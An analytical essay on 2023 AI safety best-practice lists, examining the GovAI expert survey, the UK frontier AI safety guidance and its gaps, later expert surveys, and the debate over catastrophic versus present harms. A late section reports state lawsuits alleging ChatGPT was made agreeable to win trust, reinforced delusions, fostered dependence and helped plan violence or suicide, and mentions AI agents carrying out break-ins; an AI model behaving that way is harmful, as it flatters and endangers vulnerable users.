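In *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues noted that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree with the practices most. The paper's detailed tables make this doubtful. Across all the statements, the scores in those tables average about 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. The tables show 11 academics instead of 13, which might explain part of the difference, but the number of lab staff is the same. On these figures, academics were at least as supportive as lab staff, and weighting the three groups equally would give an average of about 1.40. The conclusion about lab staff's influence on the total is the same whichever figures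 are right.

Who received an invitation could matter much more. Suppose that another 20 people had taken part and that their scores had averaged zero. The overall average would then have been

(51 × 1.39 + 20 × 0) / 71 ≈ 1.00

This would turn a result near the middle of the agreement range into "somewhat agree". The 20 people are hypothetical, and real critics might have scored most of the practices quite highly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, wants more independent scrutiny of models. Many ethics researchers would probably have supported outside audits and incident reports, but objected that the list contained too little about workers, discrimination or the people affected by AI systems. Asking people to rate practices somebody else chose can't reveal that objection.

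### The choice and wording of the statements

Schuett and colleagues took the statements from practices that labs already followed or planned, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. For instance, dangerous-capability evaluations came from current practice, and third-party audits came from a plan OpenAI had announced. At the end of the survey, respondents suggested 50 more practices, but nobody rated these.

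The Unjournal published two evaluations in May 2025 that praised the survey but questioned its sample and abstract wording. Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025) discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first evaluator warned that the sample might contain too many safety-minded people and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product.

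The second evaluator thought the choice of statements might be circular. If a list draws on what labs already do, it's not surprising that lab staff agree with it. This evaluator also questioned the paper's conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk management. The survey measured what people thought labs should do, but showing that labs were falling short would also require knowing what they were doing. Schuett and colleagues did compare the answers with public information, and noted that labs did not appear to have board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams. That comparison supports their conclusion better than the scores do, although public information may miss what companies do internally.

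Schuett and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about abstraction. They suspected that the general wording had raised agreement, and called this "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find practices with broad support that others could work out in detail. They also admitted that they hadn't asked respondents for their reasons or said when labs should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have had the next year in mind and others the period just before human-level AI.

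The defence is reasonable if the survey is a starting point for drafting standards, but weaker if someone cites it in support of a particular rule. For example, 47 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A company that would pause only after a model had helped to make a working bioweapon could agree with this, and so could a regulator who would stop training at the first sign of useful advice on making one. The two would probably disagree about most actual cases. A legislator can also learn very little from the 98% support for "appropriate" restrictions on use, because few people would oppose restrictions described that way.

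### Where the groups differed

Some of the more specific statements divided the sectors:

| What labs should do | AI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
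| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Notify parties whom a model will negatively affect | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |

Lab staff were less supportive of pausing and of telling governments what they were doing, which fits the suspicion that companies prefer practices they control. They were more supportive of letting independent researchers use their models, which fits it less well. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the tests could easily have missed a real difference. The results therefore don't establish whether the sectors disagreed on these points.

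The statement about affected parties comes closest to what many ethics researchers were asking for. Civil society rated it higher than labs did, but that comparison uses scores from only 15 lab respondents and 11 others. Across the whole sample it averaged 0.9, one of the five lowest results, and 22% of those who answered said they didn't know. The practice is hard to picture for a general-purpose model. A company that sells hiring software can tell job applicants that it will process their data, but the developer of a language model may not know that anyone will use it in hiring. The survey could not distinguish respondents who doubted that notification was feasible from those who thought it unnecessary.

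The statement about open-sourcing averaged about 1.3. Of the 51 respondents, 43 agreed with it and seven (13.7%) disagreed. Three other statements had an equal or higher percentage of disagreement, but none had more people disagreeing. The survey titled the statement "No open-sourcing", which Schuett and colleagues changed to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misconceptions. Its full wording requires a lab to demonstrate that release is sufficiently safe. Open-source advocates dispute putting this burden of proof on the developer.

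The three sectors gave this statement nearly the same score, so weighting them differently would not change the result. But almost none of the named respondents came from the community that objected to it most strongly. The survey is good evidence that people working on AGI safety in 2023 wanted developers to justify the release of powerful models, but it tells us very little about the opinions of people who build, share and study open models.

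### Later surveys with wider samples

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed a broader group for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), approaching 303 experts and receiving 76 complete responses. Only 7.9% of respondents came from industry, whereas 49% in the GovAI survey came from AI labs. AI safety specialists were still the largest group at 38.2%, but 18.4% of respondents specialised in discrimination and bias, and others worked on democracy, critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The named respondents included two people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and one from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making. Only three of the 57 people named had also been among the 33 in the GovAI paper.

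The research team was less of a change from earlier work. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, and a fourth, Noemi Dreksler of GovAI, had worked on the first survey. But Seth Lazar and Laura Weidinger, who had both argued for a sociotechnical approach, reviewed the paper.

Uuk and colleagues asked how far people agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. The practices that had done best in 2023 did well again:

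| Practice | GovAI, 2023: labs should do this | Uuk and colleagues, 2024: this would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | 98% | 62–87% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 98% | 70–86% |
| Reporting of safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not on the list | 66–75% |

The ranges in the last column cover the four kinds of risk. In the 2024 survey, risk assessments included dangerous-capability evaluations, and incident reporting included sharing security information.

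So support for these practices extended beyond the people GovAI had consulted. The near-unanimity did not recur, but the lower percentages don't show that opinion had changed or that a wider sample was more sceptical, because it is easier to agree that a company should commission an audit than that the audit would reduce discrimination. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions are generous, and several respondents said that a measure's effect depended heavily on them. Uuk and colleagues also warned that someone who thinks a measure is effective may still oppose it, for example because of its cost.

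The written comments explain some of the variation. Several experts thought that assessments before deployment would work better for concrete dangers, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, than for diffuse ones, such as effects on democracy. Some also thought that input and output filters could detect malware or a virus genome more easily than bias. Others warned that risk assessments before training could become "security theatre", or favour large firms that could afford the compliance costs. Respondents who broadly supported the practices therefore shared some of the critics' worries.

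The survey had sampling problems. The response rate was 25%, and another 29 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it. The researchers ran the survey in August, when many people were on holiday. They also acknowledged that their list of experts left out specialists in labour markets, education and the creative industries.

Uuk and colleagues changed the people surveyed more than the measures. They cite the GovAI survey among the sources for 15 of their 27 measures. They refined the list with the help of a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group, where 15 participants rated an earlier version. Some respondents proposed public consultation before deployment and ethics committees with members from different regions, but as in 2023, these suggestions came too late to be rated.

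The 2024 survey also did not repeat the statement on open-sourcing. The earlier version of the list had a separate item on releasing a model gradually before publishing its weights, but the final version merged this into a general measure on deploying models in stages. A respondent who favored gradual deployment but opposed conditions on open release could not express both views in the rating. In the comments, some experts wanted restrictions on open models above certain risk thresholds, while one strongly opposed forcing open-source models to close. Others pointed out that several measures, including identity checks on users and limits on retraining, would be difficult or impossible to apply once anyone could download a model.

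A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks, ranging from present-day harms to potential catastrophes. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can reconsider their views between them. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers ran three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and asked about the next five years. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk specialists from banks and other large companies, as well as staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

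The experts, based in 37 countries, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Concern about catastrophe therefore extended beyond the small field that GovAI had surveyed. But the experts assessed the risks, who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for them. They didn't assess a list of practices for developers, so their answers can't show whether such a broad panel would support the 50 statements or accept the one on open-sourcing.

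## What the 2023 documents left out: the UK guidance checked topic by topic

The GovAI survey could measure support only for the practices on its own list, so the contents of the 2023 lists need checking separately. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published five days before the Bletchley summit, is the best place to start because it gives developers much more detailed advice than the survey, the White House commitments or the G7 code. Critics complained that governments were reducing AI safety to technical and speculative dangers, which is true of the guidance on some topics but not on others.

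### The nine processes

Before the summit, the government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. It wrote the guidance to help readers understand and compare them, and described it as a potential menu for "a very small number of AI organisations". It did not suggest or require any particular combination of measures, and it warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. The nine processes are:

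1. Responsible capability scaling: deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and what to do as a model approaches that level.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming: testing for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, harms to society and security weaknesses.
3. Model reporting and information sharing: telling governments, other developers, users and the public about models, risks and incidents.
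4. Security controls: protecting model weights, data and computer systems from theft and tampering.
5. A reporting structure for vulnerabilities: giving outsiders a way to report flaws.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material: using watermarks or databases so that people can recognise what a model has produced.
7. Research on the risks of AI, including its effects on society.
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse: filtering requests and answers, restricting suspicious accounts and withdrawing models if necessary.
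9. Data input controls and audits: checking training data and removing material that could make a model more harmful.

Within these nine there are 42 groups of practices. Security has the most, with eight.

The first process connects the others. Suppose a company decides not to release a model that would significantly increase the risk of fraud. It would define this threshold in terms of specific test results, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It could also set a lower warning threshold to give itself time to act. For each threshold, it would commit to particular safeguards. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or reduce access. Once the safeguards were in place, it would reassess the remaining risk and inform the government before release.

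The guidance is aimed at a few companies because the government wanted safety policies to depend on capabilities, "which are the key driver of risk". Many AI ethics researchers would dispute that claim about risk. Robodebt supports their view, because the Australian scheme harmed welfare recipients by using simple income averaging to calculate debts that many of them didn't owe.

The guidance's glossary defines safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI" and sets no minimum scale for those harms. Under that definition, a hiring tool that unfairly rejects one applicant is a safety problem. So it is reasonable to ask how well the guidance covers ordinary harms, even though the government wrote it for frontier AI companies.

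### What counts against the critics

The UK guidance addresses bias in at least six of its nine processes. Under the guidance, developers should test whether a model reinforces stereotypes and whether using it to make decisions could lead to discrimination. They should describe its biases when they release it, accept reports of discrimination from outsiders, and support research on bias. They should also audit training data for groups that are missing or misrepresented, and any further data collection to fill these gaps should "respect and empower" the people concerned. Safeguards such as content filters should be checked for bias too.

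For documenting data audits, the guidance cites *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, along with a related proposal by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman. A datasheet is a standard set of questions about where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Gebru and her institute, DAIR, are among the critics of the focus on catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* appears in the same short set of footnotes.

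The guidance gives privacy similar attention. It says developers should look for personal information in training data, consider collecting less data, and accept reports that a model has leaked something private. They should also decide how long to keep records of user activity, since long retention helps investigations but intrudes on users. The guidance also recommends auditing datasets for child sexual abuse material, researching ways to prevent such crimes, and working with social media companies on tools to detect the material.

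Some of the guidance is close to a sociotechnical approach. It says developers should require the organisations that deploy their models to test them in the context where they will be used, and should give those organisations the information they need. An employer that wanted to use a model to sort job applications, for example, would have to test it on job applications. Developers should also study their systems' effects on society, with help from independent researchers and from "the lived experience of impacted communities", and consult outsiders when they set risk thresholds. They should not deny researchers access because of past or expected criticism. Following this advice would help with the access problems that testers later described to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

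Open-source advocates would find less to object to in the UK guidance than they might expect. It acknowledges that open release means losing control of a model, and it recommends small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones. But it says that open models have significant benefits for researchers, including those working on safety, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks. It neither advises against open release in general nor proposes licensing.

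The acknowledgements list the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI and data science), GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and several others, along with four scholars from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The government therefore consulted people who worked on present harms. No trade union or open-source group is on the list, and neither is DAIR or the AI Now Institute. The government also showed the document to the companies that were publishing policies.

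The acknowledgements don't show whose advice the government took. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, one of the Oxford scholars acknowledged, is a lawyer who studies how employers use algorithms to manage staff, yet the guidance includes no practice on that subject.

### Passing mentions and silences

Several other topics appear only in a sentence or a phrase. The guidance says that where developers use human feedback to train a model, "the mental wellbeing of moderators may need to be considered". These moderators may spend their days reading violent or abusive text so that a model learns not to produce it, but the guidance mentions neither their pay nor their contracts. A company that completed one of Gebru's datasheets would have to say how it paid the people who collected the data, but the guidance only suggests that developers "could look to" such forms.

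The guidance mentions environmental impacts once, in a list of effects on society that companies could consider in their risk assessments. It also mentions copyright once, as something for developers to understand before they collect training data, but it refers twice to protecting the AI companies' own intellectual property. Surveillance appears once, as an example of a dangerous capability that might spread if a company published too much about how it built a model.

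The guidance has no practice on redress for people whom an AI system has harmed. The closest provision is an appeal for users who think a company has wrongly restricted their access. A person who lost a job or a benefit because of a model's output may never have been a user, and the guidance includes no equivalent appeal for them. Under the guidance, incident reports should record who suffered harm, but their purpose is to inform the government and other companies.

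The guidance also suggests no protection for whistleblowers, although it recommends that outside security researchers be able to report vulnerabilities without facing legal action. It treats staff mainly as a possible security risk, and recommends screening, training and continued monitoring. These are sensible precautions against the theft of model weights, but without a protected way to raise concerns, an employee who takes evidence of danger to a regulator could look much like an insider threat.

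The UK guidance touches on market concentration only in two remarks about competition. It says that outside evaluators may have to withhold results that would distort the market, and that companies sharing safety information should not give some firms an advantage. Neither remark addresses the possibility that a few companies might come to control the most capable models.

The guidance mentions possible unemployment but not the use of AI to hire, monitor or dismiss workers. It also does not discuss military use of AI, though it mentions weapons as something a malicious user might try to build.

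### Four documents compared

The table applies the same check to the survey's 50 statements, the G7 code, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text of the voluntary commitments. A topic is marked "Practice" if the document gives it a heading or at least one specific instruction, and "Passing" if it appears only in a phrase, an example or a general remark.

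| Topic | UK guidance | GovAI survey | White House commitments | G7 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Practice | None | Practice | Practice |
| Privacy | Practice | None | Practice | Practice |
| Child sexual abuse material | Practice | None | None | None |
| Public participation in decisions about risk | Practice | None | Passing | Passing |
| Copyright of people whose work is in the training data | Passing | None | None | Practice |
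| Environmental costs of AI | Passing | None | None | Passing |
| Data workers' conditions | Passing (wellbeing, not pay) | None | None | None |
| Surveillance | Passing | None | None | None |
| Competition and market concentration | Passing | None | None | None |
| Children and dependent users | None | None | Passing | Passing |
| Workplace decisions | None | None | None | None |
| Redress for people harmed | None | None | None | None |
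| Whistleblowers | None | None | None | None |
| Military use | None | None | None | None |
| Moral status of AI | None | None | None | None |

Most of the rows are topics that critics called missing, so the table does not measure each document's overall quality. It would look very different if the rows were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

The survey covers none of the 15 topics. Its closest statements are about a lab's general impact on society and about notifying people whom a model will negatively affect. The word "military" appears only to describe how good a lab's information security should be. The critics' complaint is therefore much more accurate about the survey than about the government documents that followed.

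Under the White House text, companies should include bias in their red-teaming, report on it and fund research into it. The text includes a general promise to protect children. It mentions workers as people who need training to benefit from AI, and intellectual property only as a reason to guard the companies' own model weights. It mentions climate change as a problem that AI could help solve, but not the energy that AI uses.

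On copyright, the Hiroshima Process code goes further than the British guidance. One of its 11 actions covers protections for personal data and intellectual property, and encourages companies to respect copyright-protected content. The code also refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase that does not appear in the British guidance. Under the code, companies should follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which include a section on remedies for victims. A reader could stretch this into a duty of redress, but the code doesn't state one.

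None of the three government documents recommends that companies protect employees who report dangers, though all three recommend guarding against insider threats. A preoccupation with catastrophe does not easily explain this omission, because an engineer who knows that a company has hidden a bad test result would be useful to people worried about either biological weapons or discrimination. California later included whistleblower protections in its law on frontier models.

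### Fourteen categories of harm

Research on the harms of AI offers a more independent check than a list of topics chosen by critics, which will naturally show gaps where the critics said there were gaps. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) collected academic work on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They found 64 papers by following references and 114 by searching five databases, or 167 in total, since 11 papers were in both sets.

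They sorted the harms in these papers into 14 categories and three levels: individual, social and biospheric. For example, a model that writes violent text when someone mentions Muslims may hurt an individual user, and at the social level it can spread prejudice against Muslims. The biospheric level covers damage to the natural world from causes such as data centres' energy and water use and the mining of metals for their hardware.

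The next table sets their categories beside the British guidance. A paper can count in several categories.

| Category of harm | Papers (of 167) | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 72 | Practice |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 45 | Practice |
| Unreliable performance | 44 | Practice |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | Practice |
| Privacy | 29 | Practice |
| Social and economic harms | 24 | Partial: research on employment, but nothing on monopoly |
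| Legal violations | 21 | Partial: a legal basis for using data, and a phrase on copyright |
| Environmental effects | 19 | One phrase |
| Misuse | 19 | Practice |
| Lock-in and opacity | 15 | Partial: transparency, but not dependence on one supplier |
| Overdependence on AI systems | 11 | None |
| Data quality and stewardship | 8 | Practice |
| Value misalignment | 2 | Practice |
| Extreme or catastrophic harms | 2 | Practice |

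Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued that a "visibility gap" separated the harms researchers had documented from the speculative risks that dominated prominent governance efforts, citing the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process as examples. This is too strong as a description of the British guidance. The guidance has developed practices for all five of the categories with the most papers, and overdependence is the only category for which it has none.

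Their narrower argument, that governance efforts had failed to deal with unequal patterns of data, labour and resource extraction, fits the guidance much better. The guidance discusses at length what a finished model might do, but hardly mentions how building one harms other people. On the labour and natural resources needed to build AI, it has only a sentence about moderators and a phrase about the environment.

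The paper counts show which harms came up in a particular body of research, but they can't show which harms are most likely or most serious. Only two papers in the set covered extreme or catastrophic harms, which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues took as support for their view that governments were emphasising the wrong things. But their search terms included "risk", "harm" and "ethic", and not "safety", "alignment" or "catastrophic". They also excluded reports from outside academia, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. *Frontier AI Regulation* is in the set and counts towards the total for bias, although it is mainly about severe risks to public safety.

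The same counts are also awkward for the critics, because academics who wrote about these models had paid little attention to some of the subjects on which the guidance is weakest. Only one of the 167 papers dealt with the poor working conditions of data and content workers, and two dealt with monopoly or a narrowing market. However, the search was for foundation models, so it would mostly have missed older research on data work for other kinds of AI. The team also noted that a small count did not mean that researchers thought a topic unimportant.

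Eleven of the 12 authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute, one of the organisations thanked in the guidance. This shows that the government's advisers and its critics could come from the same organisation, though not that any of the 11 had commented on the guidance.

### What the survey's respondents wanted to add

The second check comes from the people whom GovAI surveyed. Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from their 50 statements and printed the suggestions in an appendix. Several could have come from an AI ethics group. Respondents proposed that labs should:

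- disclose the data and labour practices behind their models
- disclose the environmental costs
- protect whistleblowers
- take part in citizens' assemblies, on questions such as how much risk is acceptable
- set up ways for affected communities to give feedback
- say where their training data comes from.

One respondent wanted labs to limit the harm that AI systems might suffer if they are sentient or deserve moral consideration. None of the three government documents mentioned this possibility, and AI ethics researchers did not commonly ask for such limits either.

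Almost all the suggestions came from only one respondent each. The two exceptions were an internal review board and a clause committing a lab to merge with or assist another lab, presumably to avoid a dangerous race. Several respondents also raised the general need to balance profit against benefits to society. The appendix therefore isn't evidence of broad support for citizens' assemblies or for disclosing labour practices.

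Some of the AGI specialists in GovAI's sample thought, without any prompting about labour or the environment, that a list for developers should include both, which shows that these ideas were compatible with a concern about catastrophe. The government could also have used their suggestions, which were published five months before the British guidance in a paper from an institute thanked in the guidance.

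The respondents' additions did not include compensation for people harmed, action against market concentration, limits on military use, or rules for AI in hiring and dismissal. No respondent mentioned children or bias, and privacy came up only in one suggestion about auditing.

### Whether a developers' list should cover all this

A list for a few developers does not need to cover all of AI policy. The guidance expressly left out organisations working at a lower level of risk, and it referred readers to the government's March 2023 white paper for the wider approach to AI. Britain already had laws on discrimination and data protection, and courts that could award compensation. Its competition authority had published a first report on the market for general-purpose models in September 2023. Repeating all of this would have made the guidance longer and probably less useful to the engineers and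 managers who had to apply it.

This defence works well for some of the omissions. A developer can't be expected to police the concentration of its own market. Hiring and dismissal decisions mostly belong to employers, who may use software unrelated to frontier models. Redress needs a court or a regulator, because a company that has harmed someone should not be the only judge of what it owes. The use of AI in war is largely a matter for governments, although a company decides whether to sell to an army and on what terms.

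The case for leaving out whistleblowers, data workers and environmental costs is weak, because these topics concern the same handful of companies that the guidance addresses. Only the developer can tell the public how much energy it used to train a particular model, and it can decide what its contractors must pay data labellers. One line asking companies to publish the figures would have been enough to start with.

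The government also included security, even though other rules already covered it. The guidance lists eight groups of security practices and repeatedly refers developers to separate advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority. If security was important enough to repeat, leaving out labour conditions was a choice about priorities. The reason may simply have been that security agencies had advice ready to use and the summit was about risk from the models themselves. Critics could reasonably reply that present harms are usually left out for reasons like these.

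Where the guidance mentions a neglected topic, the wording is often weak. Developers should "evaluate models for societal harms", but the wellbeing of moderators only "may need to be considered". This difference has limited importance because the whole document was voluntary, but it would matter more if someone used the text as a model for law, which is how Schuett and colleagues expected best practices to develop.

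### Chatbots and the people who depend on them

Some harms received little attention from either side. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said it coached people to commit suicide while acting as their "fake friend".

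The suits also allege that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence and misleads parents, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lacked, but conceded that no system could be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Florida had already sued the company in June, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

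The British guidance anticipated some of the alleged harms. It gives the example of a healthcare chatbot that injures patients by giving them incorrect information, and says companies should accept reports of such failures. Its advice on filters and monitoring applies to a user who asks for help with an attack.

The section on misuse covers dangers caused by users, but with emotional dependence the user is the person at risk. Filters check individual requests and answers, so they could miss dependence that develops over months of friendly conversation in which no single answer looks harmful. The tests for manipulation are only slightly more relevant. The guidance describes them as checking whether a model can lie effectively or persuade people to take costly actions, and a chatbot might pass them even if a lonely teenager came to talk to no one else.

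The guidance mentions psychological harm twice, as a subject for research and as an area in which outside evaluators need expertise. It also says that evaluators should be able to study every part of a product, including interfaces that encourage particular behaviour. Its only specific warning about self-harm is that companies should not block people looking for legitimate help. That is good advice, but it addresses systems that refuse too much, whereas the states are complaining about one that allegedly went along with users too readily.

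There had been warnings about harm to chatbot users. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues described research on people who became too dependent on chatbots for mental health support, and cited cases of users who harmed themselves after toxic exchanges with AI systems. One of their sources was a March 2023 news report about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Yet only 11 of their 167 papers dealt with overdependence, and some of those were probably about people relying too much on a model's answers rather than its company. Both sides may have found the harm easy to overlook because it did not fit the usual picture of a catastrophe and was not mainly a matter of discrimination or of an institution's power over the people it judges.

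The states are relying on consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026) and want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). The states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

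This partly supports the defence of a narrow list, because the states could act under general law without special rules for frontier models. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a list of practices is supposed to help a company prevent it. Besides chatbot conversations, the states also complained about AI agents that hack computer systems, according to the title of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That is the kind of danger the 2023 lists had put first.

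## The open letter against the Bletchley summit and the claim that catastrophe crowds out present harms

On 30 October 2023, three days after the UK guidance appeared, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter about the coming summit at Bletchley Park. They called the summit "a missed opportunity" and objected to its agenda and guest list, but didn't mention the guidance.

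### The letter and the government's case

Three British organisations coordinated the letter: the TUC (Trades Union Congress), a federation of 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International signed it. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute did too, so the letter had support from both communities that objected to the 2023 lists. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also lists Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, among the signatories. The largest signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, but nobody had polled them about the summit.

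The signatories wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their identity or postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance or predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. They added that a few large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists while trying to shape the rules. They thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks. They mainly asked that the people most exposed to harm take part as equals, at Bletchley and afterwards.

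The UK Government had already explained its focus on frontier models in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It wrote that it did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national policy were better places to deal with them. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify the summit's attention. His representative, Matt Clifford, had said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*.

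The closest thing to a reply came the day after the letter, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations. Officials cited 24 events with businesses, charities and researchers, and wrote that the new AI Safety Institute would examine risks ranging from bias and disinformation to cyberattacks and biosecurity. The six consultation partners they named included the Royal Society and techUK, a technology trade association, but no trade union.

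The guest list was less closed than the letter suggested. The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees included AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. But attending didn't satisfy them, and on 1 November they and nine other participants signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which was more specific than the letter. They called for governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing of AI systems, give victims a means of redress and let regulators impose sanctions. They also conceded that they were a small group and could not speak for everyone affected by AI.

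Sunak asked in his speech how Britain could write laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This is a reasonable worry about models that nobody has built, but a weak reason not to act on welfare or hiring software. The communique's signatories could point to a decade of evidence about such systems, and to laws that already covered them.

### Earlier versions of the complaint

Critics had been making similar arguments since the spring. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four responded to the call for a pause, before the first of the 2023 best-practice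 lists came out in May.

The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that harm from AI follows from the acts of the people and corporations who deploy it. The statement urges regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports the harms it listed, which were the exploitation of workers and taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Axbom (2023) reproduces the statement's warning that visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse are a dangerous distraction.

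Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 made the most prominent version of the argument that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. A few weeks earlier, leading AI researchers and company executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The editorial urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race each other, attracted investment, weakened the case for regulation and allowed a narrow group of executives and technologists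 to dominate the debate.

These texts combine four claims:

- Present harms are more certain than catastrophic ones.
- Present harms fall mainly on people with less power.
- Attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms.
- Dealing with present harms is the best preparation for future risks.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Those who signed the extinction statement, for instance, could agree that present harms are more certain and still think the statement was worth signing.

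### Certainty and the size of the stakes

Present harms are more certain than a future catastrophe. Robodebt's victims have already received unlawful demands for money, whereas a catastrophe remains a forecast, even though OpenAI agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026 showed that dangerous cyber capabilities are real. The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models.

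It doesn't follow that governments should ignore the less certain risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial with a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example was the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100.

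For AI, Price suggested commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A risk that small still matters when it applies to everyone. If an event has a one in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800

Price considered two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price answered that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements. The second, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, a vivid enough story about disaster could block almost any activity. Price thought this did not apply to AI, because worried experts gave probabilities that were far from tiny.

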